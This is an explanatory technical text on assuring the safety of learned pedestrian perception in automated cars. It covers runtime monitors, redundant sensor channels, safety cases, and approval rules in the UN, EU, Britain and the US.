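Proofs can cover much more when the input is not an image. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers about the aircraft, so engineers can state a property for whole ranges of flight situations, and three tools settled all 186 problems in the competition. Similar proofs might be possible for a small planning network that receives a list of objects, but they would apply to a real pedestrian only if the perception system had put that pedestrian on the list.

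## Independent sensors, runtime monitors and end-to-end driving

Neither tests nor proofs can show that a network will detect every pedestrian, but engineers can design backups in the rest of the vehicle so that a missed pedestrian does not lead to a crash. This lowers the performance they have to demonstrate for the network itself, but they then need evidence that these backups work when the network fails.

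### A simple monitor for a complex function

In 2016, Koopman and Wagner recommended separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions in a monitor/actuator pair. The actuator is the complex part, such as a driving system with several trained networks, and proposes where the car should go. The monitor checks each proposal and shuts the actuator down if the check fails. Engineers can develop the monitor as conventional software at a high ASIL, with a full specification and readable code. A dangerous manoeuvre gets through only if the monitor fails too.

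A monitor might compare the free distance ahead with the distance the car needs to stop:

```
stopping_distance = speed * 0.5 + speed**2 / (2 * 7)
if free_distance < stopping_distance:
    start_safe_stop()
```

Here the speed is in metres per second, and the car reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². A reviewer can check these lines as easily as those of the speed limiter. The difficult part is the value of `free_distance`. If the camera network supplies it, the monitor will miss the same pedestrians as the network. A conventional program can calculate it from lidar or radar data, much as Salay and Czarnecki proposed for obstacles, but that program may also stop the car for a plastic bag. (Many mobile robots use a safety laser scanner in this role.)

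In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues consider traditional runtime monitors insufficient for autonomous cars. In their design, the main system must submit a certificate with each proposed action, containing evidence that the action is safe, such as a set of lidar points showing that the lane ahead is clear. Checking this evidence is much easier than finding it, so the monitor that checks it can be small enough for engineers to verify.

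When the check fails on a factory machine, the monitor can cut the power, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway still has to steer, brake and avoid other traffic. Koopman and Wagner therefore suggest a "safing mission", a short drive to a safe stop under the control of a simpler backup system. Stopping from 120 km/h with gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about 17 seconds and 280 metres.

The backup can be much less reliable than the main system because it runs only briefly. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 hours of operation, which would be unacceptable for normal driving. Its chance of failing during a 20-second stop is 1 in 180,000. If the car needs such a stop every 100 hours, the backup will fail during a stop about once every 18 million hours of driving. This calculation assumes that the backup is working when the stop begins, so the car has to test it regularly. It also assumes that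 whatever disabled the main system, such as dense fog, does not affect the backup.

### When both channels miss

A second complete perception channel can compensate for misses that a simple monitor would not catch. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 object in 1,000, and the car reacts if either of them reports something. The probability that both miss the same object is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

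where p is each channel's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation ρ | Both channels miss | If one misses, the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 60% |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it makes joint misses a hundred times as frequent as independence would.

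Such a correlation can arise even if neither channel influences the other. Suppose 0.5 per cent of encounters happen in fog. Each channel misses 10 per cent of objects in fog and 0.05 per cent in clear air, so its overall miss rate is again about 1 in 1,000. Even if the channels' misses are independent within each condition, both channels miss the same object in about 1 in 20,000 encounters, and nearly all of these joint misses happen in fog. Engineers therefore have to compare the channels separately in each difficult condition.

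The rule for combining the channels also matters. If each channel also reports a ghost in 1 of 1,000 situations, independent channels give these results:

| The car reacts if | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels reports an object | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Both channels report it | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three channels report it | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

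With two channels, engineers can make one kind of error rare only by making the other more frequent. A third channel reduces both but requires more hardware.

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions, but three systems that estimate the position of a lane will usually give three different answers. For such cases Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, proposes Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system estimates the lane, and the guardian checks whether the estimate is valid. The car uses the primary's estimate if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback system's estimate otherwise. The result is wrong only if at least two systems fail. Either the guardian accepts a wrong estimate from the primary, or an error in the primary or the guardian makes the car switch to a fallback that is also wrong. If each system fails independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result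 is at most 3ε², the same as for a majority vote.

### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate how much testing is needed from German traffic statistics. Human drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident they cause. If automated cars must be ten times safer and perception is allowed half of the remaining risk, perception can cause at most one fatal accident per 5 billion kilometres. Demonstrating this directly takes about 15 billion kilometres without such an accident.

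If two channels fail independently, each may fail once in about 71,000 kilometres and both will fail together only once in about 5 billion, because 71,000 squared is about 5 billion. Testing each channel then takes only about 260,000 kilometres, which cuts the total test distance by a factor of almost 29,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, however, two channels that just meet this requirement would fail together about every 700,000 kilometres.

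Mobileye has built its development programme on this argument. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two test vehicles, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. In many cars, each sensor contributes only part of a common model of the surroundings. Mobileye wants each of these two channels to detect everything and build a complete model by itself. It says validating a channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, while a system that merges the sensor data early needs hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* puts the second figure only at "millions", so the claimed saving differs between the two documents by a factor of about a hundred.

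The arithmetic is sound if the channels are independent. Mobileye treats the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' miss probabilities, and says that separating the sensor types increases independence. The company's own *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) is more careful. It requires only approximate independence, in which two channels fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

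P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

If c is 100, each channel has to be ten times as reliable as under full independence and takes ten times as long to test, which is still far less testing than the merged system needs. According to the 2017 paper, approximate independence should hold because misses and ghosts are treated separately. In heavy rain, for example, a camera may miss a car while a lidar reports a ghost, so the two do not make the same kind of mistake.

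This argument is plausible, but developers still have to show that c is small. Suppose each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. To confirm by testing that c is at most 100, engineers would have to show that the channels fail together no more than once in 100 million hours. By the formula for failure-free tests, this takes 300 million hours, which is the test they wanted to avoid. *True Redundancy* gives no measured correlation between Mobileye's two channels. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, add that making failures rare is not enough, because a developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks.

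### Measured correlations

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often networks fail together. They used small images of handwritten characters and everyday objects, and varied the networks' training data, design and starting weights. Even the most different networks had failure correlations close to 0.60. Using a special loss to train groups of up to five networks could bring the average correlation down to zero, but each network then made more errors.

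To imitate different sensors, they showed the networks up to five different two-dimensional views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more, but not nearly enough to treat the channels as independent in the calculation. The results are only a rough guide to road vehicles, because a camera and a radar differ more than two views of the same digit, and the correlation may be different for detectors with much lower error rates. But the experiments show that developers cannot assume two networks' errors are independent just because the networks were trained separately.

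Two channels can also share causes of failure unrelated to the sensors. If the same labelling instructions omit electric scooters, both networks may learn to ignore them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. It also describes faults in which wear or a slightly displaced sensor combines with an outside disturbance. The symptoms can look like ordinary variation in the scene, so a detector designed for single faults may miss them.

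*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes recording whether a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree about each object, and explaining the disagreements by the object's properties. Developers could use this to find, say, a type of pedestrian that only the lidar detects. They could then count how often the camera alone has to detect pedestrians that the lidar tends to miss. But to count the objects that both detectors miss, they need labels from people or another sensor, because those objects cause no disagreement.

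### Unusual inputs and uncertainty

A monitor can also detect signs that a network is likely to be wrong. An out-of-distribution monitor measures how much an input differs from the training data. One common method stores the embeddings of the training images. In operation, the monitor calculates the distance from each new image's embedding to the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. A camera image of a flooded road, for example, might be far from everything in the training set.

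An unusual input does not always cause an error, and errors also occur on ordinary inputs. The network may detect a pedestrian on a flooded road but miss one in dark clothes at dusk. The pedestrian at dusk takes up only a few hundred pixels of an otherwise ordinary street, so the image as a whole may be close to many training images.

Uncertainty estimates apply to the network's output. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, each time with some randomly chosen neurons switched off. If the confidence for "pedestrian" stays between 0.88 and 0.92, uncertainty is fairly low, but if it ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, the car should slow down. Ten runs take about ten times as much computing as one, which is a problem for a system that has to process ten images a second.

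For a detector, uncertainty is usually attached to the boxes it reports. A pedestrian without a box has no uncertainty value, so developers who want to find misses have to examine the weaker candidates that the detector discards. The method also does not help when every run classifies a scooter rider as a pedestrian with high confidence.

Other monitors check whether the output is plausible over time. A person running at 5 metres per second moves half a metre between two frames taken a tenth of a second apart, so a jump of four metres is almost certainly an error. In the Tempe crash, the system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian during the period from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact. A monitor that braked in response to this instability could have reacted at the end of that period. At 70 km/h, a car covers 52 metres in 2.7 seconds and can stop in about 37 metres with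 half a second's delay and firm braking. This assessment benefits from hindsight, however, and a developer would also have to find out how often such a monitor brakes unnecessarily, for example because the classification of a roadside bush keeps changing.

### What false alarms cost

Researchers often report a monitor's false-alarm rate at the threshold where it detects 95 per cent of unusual inputs. A rate of 1 per cent would be a good result on many benchmarks, but a car that braked on every alarm would brake too often to be usable.

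Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for ordinary images and mean 4 for unusual ones, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.36 detects 95 per cent of the unusual images and raises a false alarm on 0.9 per cent of the ordinary ones. At ten images a second, that is about 330 false alarms an hour, or one every 11 seconds on average.

If the manufacturer accepts one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million images, the threshold has to rise to about 5.4, and the same monitor then detects only 8 per cent of the unusual images. A single benchmark figure is therefore little help in judging how well a monitor would work in a car.

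Waiting for several alarms in a row removes isolated false alarms, but it helps less when the cause persists, such as a strange shadow that stays in view for two seconds. It also delays the reaction to real danger. Waiting for ten images takes a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. A milder response is often more sensible than waiting. The car can slow down a little on the first alarm, increase its distance from other vehicles, and brake hard only if lidar or radar also shows an obstacle. Developers can tolerate many more false alarms if each one only saves a recording for them to review.

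### Monitors that compare sensors

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares the object lists from a camera and a lidar. It calculates a safety zone around the car from speed, steering angle and other values, and ignores objects outside that zone. It compares the remaining objects by class, distance, width and height. If an object in one list has no match in the other, the monitor reports an inconsistency, and the car is meant to respond by limiting its functions.

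The researchers tested the monitor in three scenes with a stationary one-eighth-scale model car. A wooden figure that only the lidar camera could detect triggered the alarm inside the safety zone but not outside it. When both sensors detected a traffic light, the monitor correctly reported agreement. These results show that the program follows its rules, but the tests did not measure its detection and false-alarm rates in traffic. The researchers left the car's reaction to future work.

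A more serious limitation is that the monitor reports two empty object lists as consistent, so it gives no alarm when both channels miss the same pedestrian. Such shared errors are quite likely in this design because the test car's two channels used the same type of detector and the distance measurements came from the lidar camera.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) compares camera, lidar, radar and their fused output in a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo software. This gives six pairs to check for missed, misplaced and misclassified objects. If the camera disagrees with the other three and they agree among themselves, the camera is probably wrong. But if the camera and lidar both miss an object that the radar detects, the same reasoning may lead to the wrong conclusion that the radar is at fault. The fused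 output is not an independent check, because the software calculates it from the three sensors.

### Correcting the estimate

A car can act on a more cautious estimate of its surroundings instead of raising an alarm. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They recorded 5,000 pairs, each consisting of a true position and the corresponding perception output, in 20 kinds of weather and on three roads. They then used the pairs to train a second, small network to estimate the range of true situations that could have produced a given output.

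In operation, the controller uses the riskiest situation in this range. If the camera network estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away, and the range is 18 to 34 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 18 metres. In theory, the car stays safe as long as the true situation is always inside the estimated range and the controller can handle the riskiest case.

Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the camera networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and left its lane or hit the other car in the remaining 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 per cent) safe. The corrected drives took on average 2.8 per cent longer than drives with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe simply by driving very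 slowly.

In the other 12 scenarios, the true situation was sometimes outside the estimated range. This happened in 8.8 per cent of separate test data, although the safety argument requires that it never happen. The controller seems to matter too, since the correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third. A manufacturer that changes the controller would therefore have to repeat the tests, even if the perception network and its correction stay the same.

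*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines a neural network's uncertainty with the conditions outside the car. Its example is a self-parking car. Engineers start with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace it back to conditions such as rain, fog or low light. They turn this analysis into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, which also includes the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, and how thorough the tests were. When the car's sensors detect rain, the program recalculates the confidence level for the object detector.

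This addresses a weakness of uncertainty estimates, because a network can be confident in conditions for which it has little training data. However, experts initially estimate many of the probabilities, and the result can be no better than these estimates, however precise it looks. Rules learned from simulations also need review because they can contradict each other. In a published example, at 60 km/h in light rain, one rule puts the car inside its permitted conditions and another puts it outside. The system is a proof of concept, and its usefulness depends on how well the calculated confidence predicts actual misses.

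### Driving without an object list

All these comparisons and corrections need an intermediate result, such as a list of objects or the distance to the car ahead. An end-to-end network might not produce one, because whatever it has recognised may exist only as the values of its neurons.

Testers use the object list to count missed objects, and investigators use it to look for the cause of a crash. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because the system had recorded a class and a predicted path for the pedestrian. If a purely end-to-end car failed to brake for a pedestrian, investigators would have the images and the braking command. They could not easily tell whether the network had failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted that she would stop, or detected the danger and still planned the wrong path.

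Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the best-known example of end-to-end driving in production cars, and Tesla also uses it for its robotaxis. Other companies combine end-to-end learning with components built for particular purposes. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes such a mixture, and GM's *Compound AI* (2026) claims that the whole industry is moving towards them. The label "end-to-end" is therefore a poor guide to what is in a car, and an assessor needs to know which intermediate results the system produces and whether the driving path depends on them.

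Developers have good reason to avoid a fixed object list, because the engineers who design one decide in advance what the planner can know. If the list gives only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner cannot take into account that she is looking at her phone. Statisticians use the term "bias" for the error that such simplifications build into a system. Mobileye concedes in *Autonomous decisions the bias variance tradeoff in self driving technology* that a subsystem that skips the object list can reduce this bias.

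Mobileye objects to pure end-to-end driving because of variance, the errors a flexible network makes when it has too little training data. In such a system, only more data can reduce these errors. Car makers apparently ask Mobileye for ten million hours of driving between critical failures. Without redundancy, developers would need about 30 million failure-free hours to demonstrate this, and they would have to start again after each retraining. Mobileye's *Driving AI* adds that rare situations remain underrepresented even in very large datasets, and cites a public tracker of Tesla's system as evidence.

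Mobileye sells a competing design, and trackers that rely on drivers' reports are not controlled experiments. A company with a million customer cars could also collect 30 million hours in a month if each drove for an hour a day. But failures are hard to count while a driver supervises the car, because if she brakes early, nobody knows whether the car would have braked by itself. Sifakis and Harel, who have no such commercial interest, reach a similar conclusion in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. They argue that end-to-end learning is not trustworthy enough and that traditional model-based methods cannot cope with the task's complexity, so they recommend a hybrid.

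### Restoring something to check

Developers can train an end-to-end network to report objects as well as a path. The loss then has two parts:

L = L_path + λ × L_objects

where λ determines how much the object reports count. Testers can measure misses again, and monitors can compare the reports with lidar data. However, the two outputs need not agree. Suppose testers examine 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian:

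| | Path avoids the pedestrian | Path does not avoid her |
|---|---|---|
| Network reports her | 985 | 5 |
| Network does not report her | 8 | 2 |

Testing only the object reports reveals ten misses, eight of them harmless. It does not reveal five of the seven dangerous encounters, in which the network reported the pedestrian but drove towards her anyway. Testers therefore have to check the object reports and the path in the same encounters. They can also remove the pedestrian from a simulated scene and see whether the path changes. If it does not, the network was probably not responding to her.

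A second remedy is a rule-based layer that checks the learned path, which brings back the monitor/actuator pair. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from its 2017 paper, includes a formula for the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ (2b₁) − v₂² ÷ (2b₂)

The following car drives at speed v₁ and may accelerate at a during its response time t, then brakes at b₁ or more. The car ahead drives at v₂ and brakes at b₂ or less. If both drive at 100 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b₁ = 4 m/s² and b₂ = 8 m/s², the minimum safe distance between them is about 69 metres.

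The rule gives the right answer only if the layer has an accurate position for the other car. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, all three controllers used the RSS formula for emergency braking, yet 45 of 54 scenarios were unsafe with the camera networks. A rule-based layer therefore needs its own perception, preferably from another sensor.

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and text into driving actions, add a further hazard because a passenger can type an instruction, such as "overtake now", that may be dangerous to follow. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two reusable argument patterns, one for showing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for showing that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern divides its claim into situations such as intersections, lane changes and reversing, until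 evidence can support each part. The paper also extends the usual hazard analysis to list safe instructions and their expected results, because a system that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first pattern.

Yu and colleagues applied the patterns to SimLingo, a research system that drives with a single camera in the CARLA simulator. Their safety case includes the claim that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly, but neither pattern shows how to support it. A car may correctly refuse an instruction to overtake and still hit a pedestrian it has not recognised. They plan further patterns for uncertainty and for inconsistencies in perception. For now, developers of such a car would have to support the claim about the camera with the tests and monitors described above, but SimLingo has no second sensor to compare its results with.

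## The safety case and the approval of automated vehicles

A manufacturer about to release a car with a learned pedestrian detector has dataset checks, test results, perhaps a few proofs, and measurements of the backup sensors. None of these is enough alone, so a safety case combines them into a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe in a stated context. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, quote an international standard that calls a safety case a "reasoned, auditable artefact" and requires it to state its assumptions openly.

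### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case begins with a claim, which is a statement that could turn out to be false. The context gives the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. Evidence consists of test reports, reviews and measurements, and the argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. Because the main claim is usually too broad to test directly, engineers divide it into smaller ones, often in a diagram called Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In text form, a very short case might look like this:

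```
CLAIM     The pedestrian detector is safe enough for this car
CONTEXT   City streets, daylight, no snow, up to 50 km/h;
          a lidar channel can also trigger braking
ARGUMENT  A sets a limit, B to D show that the network meets it,
          and E deals with the misses that remain

A  One late or missed detection in 1,000 encounters is tolerable
   Evidence: hazard analysis, accident statistics
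B  The training data meet their requirements
   Evidence: dataset checks, label reviews
C  The network stays within the limit on the test set
   Evidence: 3,000 independent encounters, none late or missed
D  The test encounters resemble those on the road
   Evidence: comparison with randomly recorded encounters
E  The lidar detects most pedestrians that the camera misses
   Evidence: labelled recordings of camera misses
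```

Step D is the weakest. Suppose 2 per cent of the pedestrians on the road are of kinds that the test set lacks, such as people carrying large boxes, and the network misses 10 per cent of them. Even if it detects everybody else, it misses the pedestrian in 0.2 per cent of all encounters, which is twice the limit. Another 30,000 test encounters from the same source would not reveal the problem.

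Engineers can search a random sample of recordings for kinds of pedestrian missing from the test set. By the 3 ÷ p rule, they would have to find none in 3,000 encounters to show that such pedestrians are too rare to break the limit. Somebody also has to judge what counts as a new kind. A better method would be to draw the test encounters at random from the streets where the car will drive, although those streets may change by next year.

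Doubts about the separate steps also add up. If engineers give A, C, D and E each a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20 per cent. B is left out of this sum because, if C and D are true, the network meets its limit however it was trained. B provides further evidence in case the tests are misleading, but it helps less if the training data and the tests are based on the same list of conditions, as in Hawkins's traffic-sign example.

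### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

The University of York published a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns a trained component. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) has six stages:

| Stage | Work on the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Take the safety requirements from the vehicle's hazard analysis and state which of them the detector must fulfil, and where |
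| 2. Safety requirements | Turn them into measurable limits, for example on late detections in rain |
| 3. Data management | Specify and check separate datasets for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Model learning | Train candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons |
| 5. Model verification | Test the chosen network on data that its developers have not used |
| 6. Model deployment | Install it in the car, test it with the other components and check in operation that the assumptions hold |

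Each AMLAS stage has an argument pattern, a GSN template that engineers fill in with their own claims and evidence. If verification fails, they return to an earlier stage, often to the data. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that AMLAS is generic because it assumes no specific strengths or shortcomings of AI. For example, the template has a place for evidence that the data are complete, but it doesn't list specific gaps to check for, such as the people in bus shelters whom the labellers left out.

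ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an assurance argument, which is narrower than the vehicle's safety case because it only has to show that the AI system meets its assigned safety requirements. Developers have to account for remaining errors and update the argument when the system or its surroundings change.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 and drafted under Koopman's leadership, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case must address, along with typical pitfalls, and leaves the choice of technique to the developer, whereas ISO 26262 recommends techniques. A developer who considers a topic irrelevant generally has to explain why. The topics include adversarial inputs and non-deterministic behaviour, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026).

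UL 4600 lists topics to address rather than techniques to use, so it goes out of date more slowly in a field where testing methods change every year. The drawback is that it sets no pass mark. A manufacturer could write a paragraph on every topic and still have a weak case, so the outcome depends heavily on the assessor.

### Catalogues of known problems

Engineers can also look for gaps in a safety case by checking it against a catalogue of common problems with trained networks. Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch list fourteen "safety concerns" in four groups: the open world in which the car drives, the data, the characteristics of the network, and its evaluation. They use "safety concern" to mean the source of a weakness rather than the error itself. For instance, the training data may lack a certain design of stop sign. When the car meets one, the network fails to recognise it,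 and the car may drive on. No hazard results if the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping.

They catalogue causes because the same error can need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because someone deliberately placed a sticker on it or because the training data did not include that sign design. Adding images of the design to the training data would do little to prevent errors caused by the sticker. The same causes also recur across projects, while remedies usually have to be adapted to each system.

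Schnitzer and colleagues turn such a catalogue into a procedure. A team first selects the concerns relevant to its system, then breaks each one down until it can be measured. "Lack of robustness" is too broad to measure, but for a driverless train it can be narrowed to detection in fog or heavy rain. The team then writes a pass-or-fail requirement, and measures and improves the system until it passes. Some requirements need human judgement. For poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues propose that a set number of independent experts must approve the documented reasons. The team records the results in a table that an auditor can filter, for example by stage of development.

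Schnitzer and colleagues aim to demonstrate "the absence of AI safety concerns", which is too ambitious. Every network makes some errors in fog, so passing a requirement can only show that the errors stay below a threshold. They themselves warn that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence, and they want safety, AI and domain experts to discuss what each result means for the whole system.

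Pavlitska and colleagues also consider deliberate attacks. They rate five limitations of neural networks (poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness) twice, once with the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and once with the threat analysis from the car industry's cybersecurity standard. In the threat analysis, poor generalisation and lack of robustness carry the highest risks. In one of their scenarios, a sticker causes the network to detect an empty road where there is a vehicle.

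Step C of the example assumes that nobody is trying to cause a miss. A sticker that occurs by chance once in a million encounters hardly affects the miss rate, but an attacker can put it on the same van every day. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and some are debatable. For example, they rate it as easy to slip manipulated images into the training data, which is plausible for images from the internet but less so for a manufacturer's own recordings.

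### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most of its competitors. The top claim in the safety case it described in 2023 is the absence of unreasonable risk. Under this claim, the company groups hazards by whether they arise from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour or everyday operation, such as a passenger leaving a door open. Evidence comes from hazard analyses, simulated and staged conflicts, and driving on public roads. In some of the simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its car with a model of a human driver who is never distracted or impaired, a stricter standard than the average driver in crash statistics.

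Before a release, Waymo's specialists compare the results with acceptance criteria, and senior staff decide whether to go ahead. The software must meet several criteria together, so a low predicted crash rate cannot by itself make up for poor behaviour towards pedestrians. Outsiders can judge whether this procedure is sensible, but Waymo does not publish the full evidence and thresholds, so the published documents do not show how often its network misses a pedestrian at night.

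### Arguing for a decision already taken

Safety cases are much older than learned perception, and one of their best-known failures comes from military aviation. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the preparation of the safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more broadly that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion. She would rather have them look for ways in which the system is unsafe.

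This could happen with the pedestrian detector. Suppose the launch date is fixed, and the network misses 2 of the 3,000 pedestrians in the release test. The result then supports a miss rate no better than about 0.2 per cent, so step C fails. An engineer notices that parked cars partly hid both pedestrians and suggests that such encounters lie outside the intended conditions. With those encounters excluded, the test has no misses and the claim holds again. Nobody has lied, and the written argument may look reasonable.

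An independent assessor would ask whether the rule for excluding hidden pedestrians existed before the test. Independent assessment is probably the most useful safeguard, but the manufacturer often pays the assessor, and few people understand both safety engineering and neural networks well enough to do the job.

Developers can also record counter-arguments, called defeaters, in the safety case itself. For example, if the system missed two ordinary pedestrians beside parked cars, that finding would remain an open objection until someone answered it with evidence. This makes an inconvenient result harder to overlook, though a team under pressure can still accept a poor answer.

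The third reply is to attach measurable indicators to the claims, as UL 4600 requires. If the camera should miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, engineers can count how often the lidar reports one that the camera has missed. In 100,000 encounters there should be at most about 100 such cases, give or take 10 or so by chance. If there are 150, the claim is almost certainly false, whatever the argument says. A low count is less informative because it omits pedestrians whom both sensors missed. Indicators are also most useful once many cars are on the road, so before a release they can supplement an assessor but not replace one. (The next section covers monitoring and recalls.)

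### What authorities examine

An authority can inspect the training data, read the safety argument, test the car's behaviour, or wait to see the car's safety record after release. Most approval rules combine several of these, and none of the five approval systems below clearly makes inspecting the training data a separate condition.

| | Training data | Argument | Behaviour before release | Later record |
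|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | At most through the safety case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | At most through the manufacturer's documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Great Britain | Detailed rules still to come | Expected | Yes | Yes |
| United States (federal) | No | Not routinely | No general approval test | Yes |
| China | Unclear | Yes, in the pilot programme | Yes | Yes |

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members generally recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

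The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for making the rules national law. A country can decline, but must then give its reasons in writing.

Manufacturers have to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They also need a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the company, and have to report serious occurrences after release. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explains that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods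 with pass/fail criteria. That suits learned perception, since a network could pass a fixed set of track tests and still miss unusual pedestrians. It also makes approval depend on how well officials can judge an argument.

Officials in one country may have to trust those in another. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's provisions on the competence of authorities also apply to countries that only receive an approval, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority granting it. A manufacturer might therefore prefer to apply to a lenient authority, although mutual recognition of ordinary car approvals carries the same risk.

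The car should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but this standard is also open to interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a British proposal of May 2026 in which the manufacturer explains how it has applied the standard, and may use either a model of a reference driver or a description of good driving behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore measure their cars against different drivers. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

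The European Union incorporates regulations made under the 1958 agreement into its own type-approval system, as the European Commission (2025) describes. In type approval, an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU has also had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for small series. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept, audit its safety management and have the vehicle tested. The manufacturer must also report on its cars in use.

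The EU's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for training data, including that they be relevant and sufficiently representative. Pavlitska and colleagues count autonomous driving among the high-risk uses to which the Act's safeguards apply. However, most of these safeguards do not apply directly to vehicles under type approval. Instead, the Commission must take them into account when it writes new type-approval rules. A European authority may therefore one day have to examine training data under vehicle law rather than the AI Act.

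Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. These rules respond unusually directly to the worry about one-sided safety cases. But the Act leaves the detailed evidence to later regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully only in the second half of 2027.

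In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve models before sale. No federal standard yet tests whether an automated car recognises pedestrians. NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls, and some states, notably California, require their own permits. Companies must also report certain crashes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes involving automated driving systems from June to the end of 2025. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies about crashes contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, figures that also include driver assistance systems.

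Cars that do not meet every federal standard, for example because they have no steering wheel, need an exemption. NHTSA now combines these exemptions with operating permissions that it can change later, so a company may start with a few slow vehicles in one district and expand. For these exemptions, the agency does look at a system's capabilities in advance.

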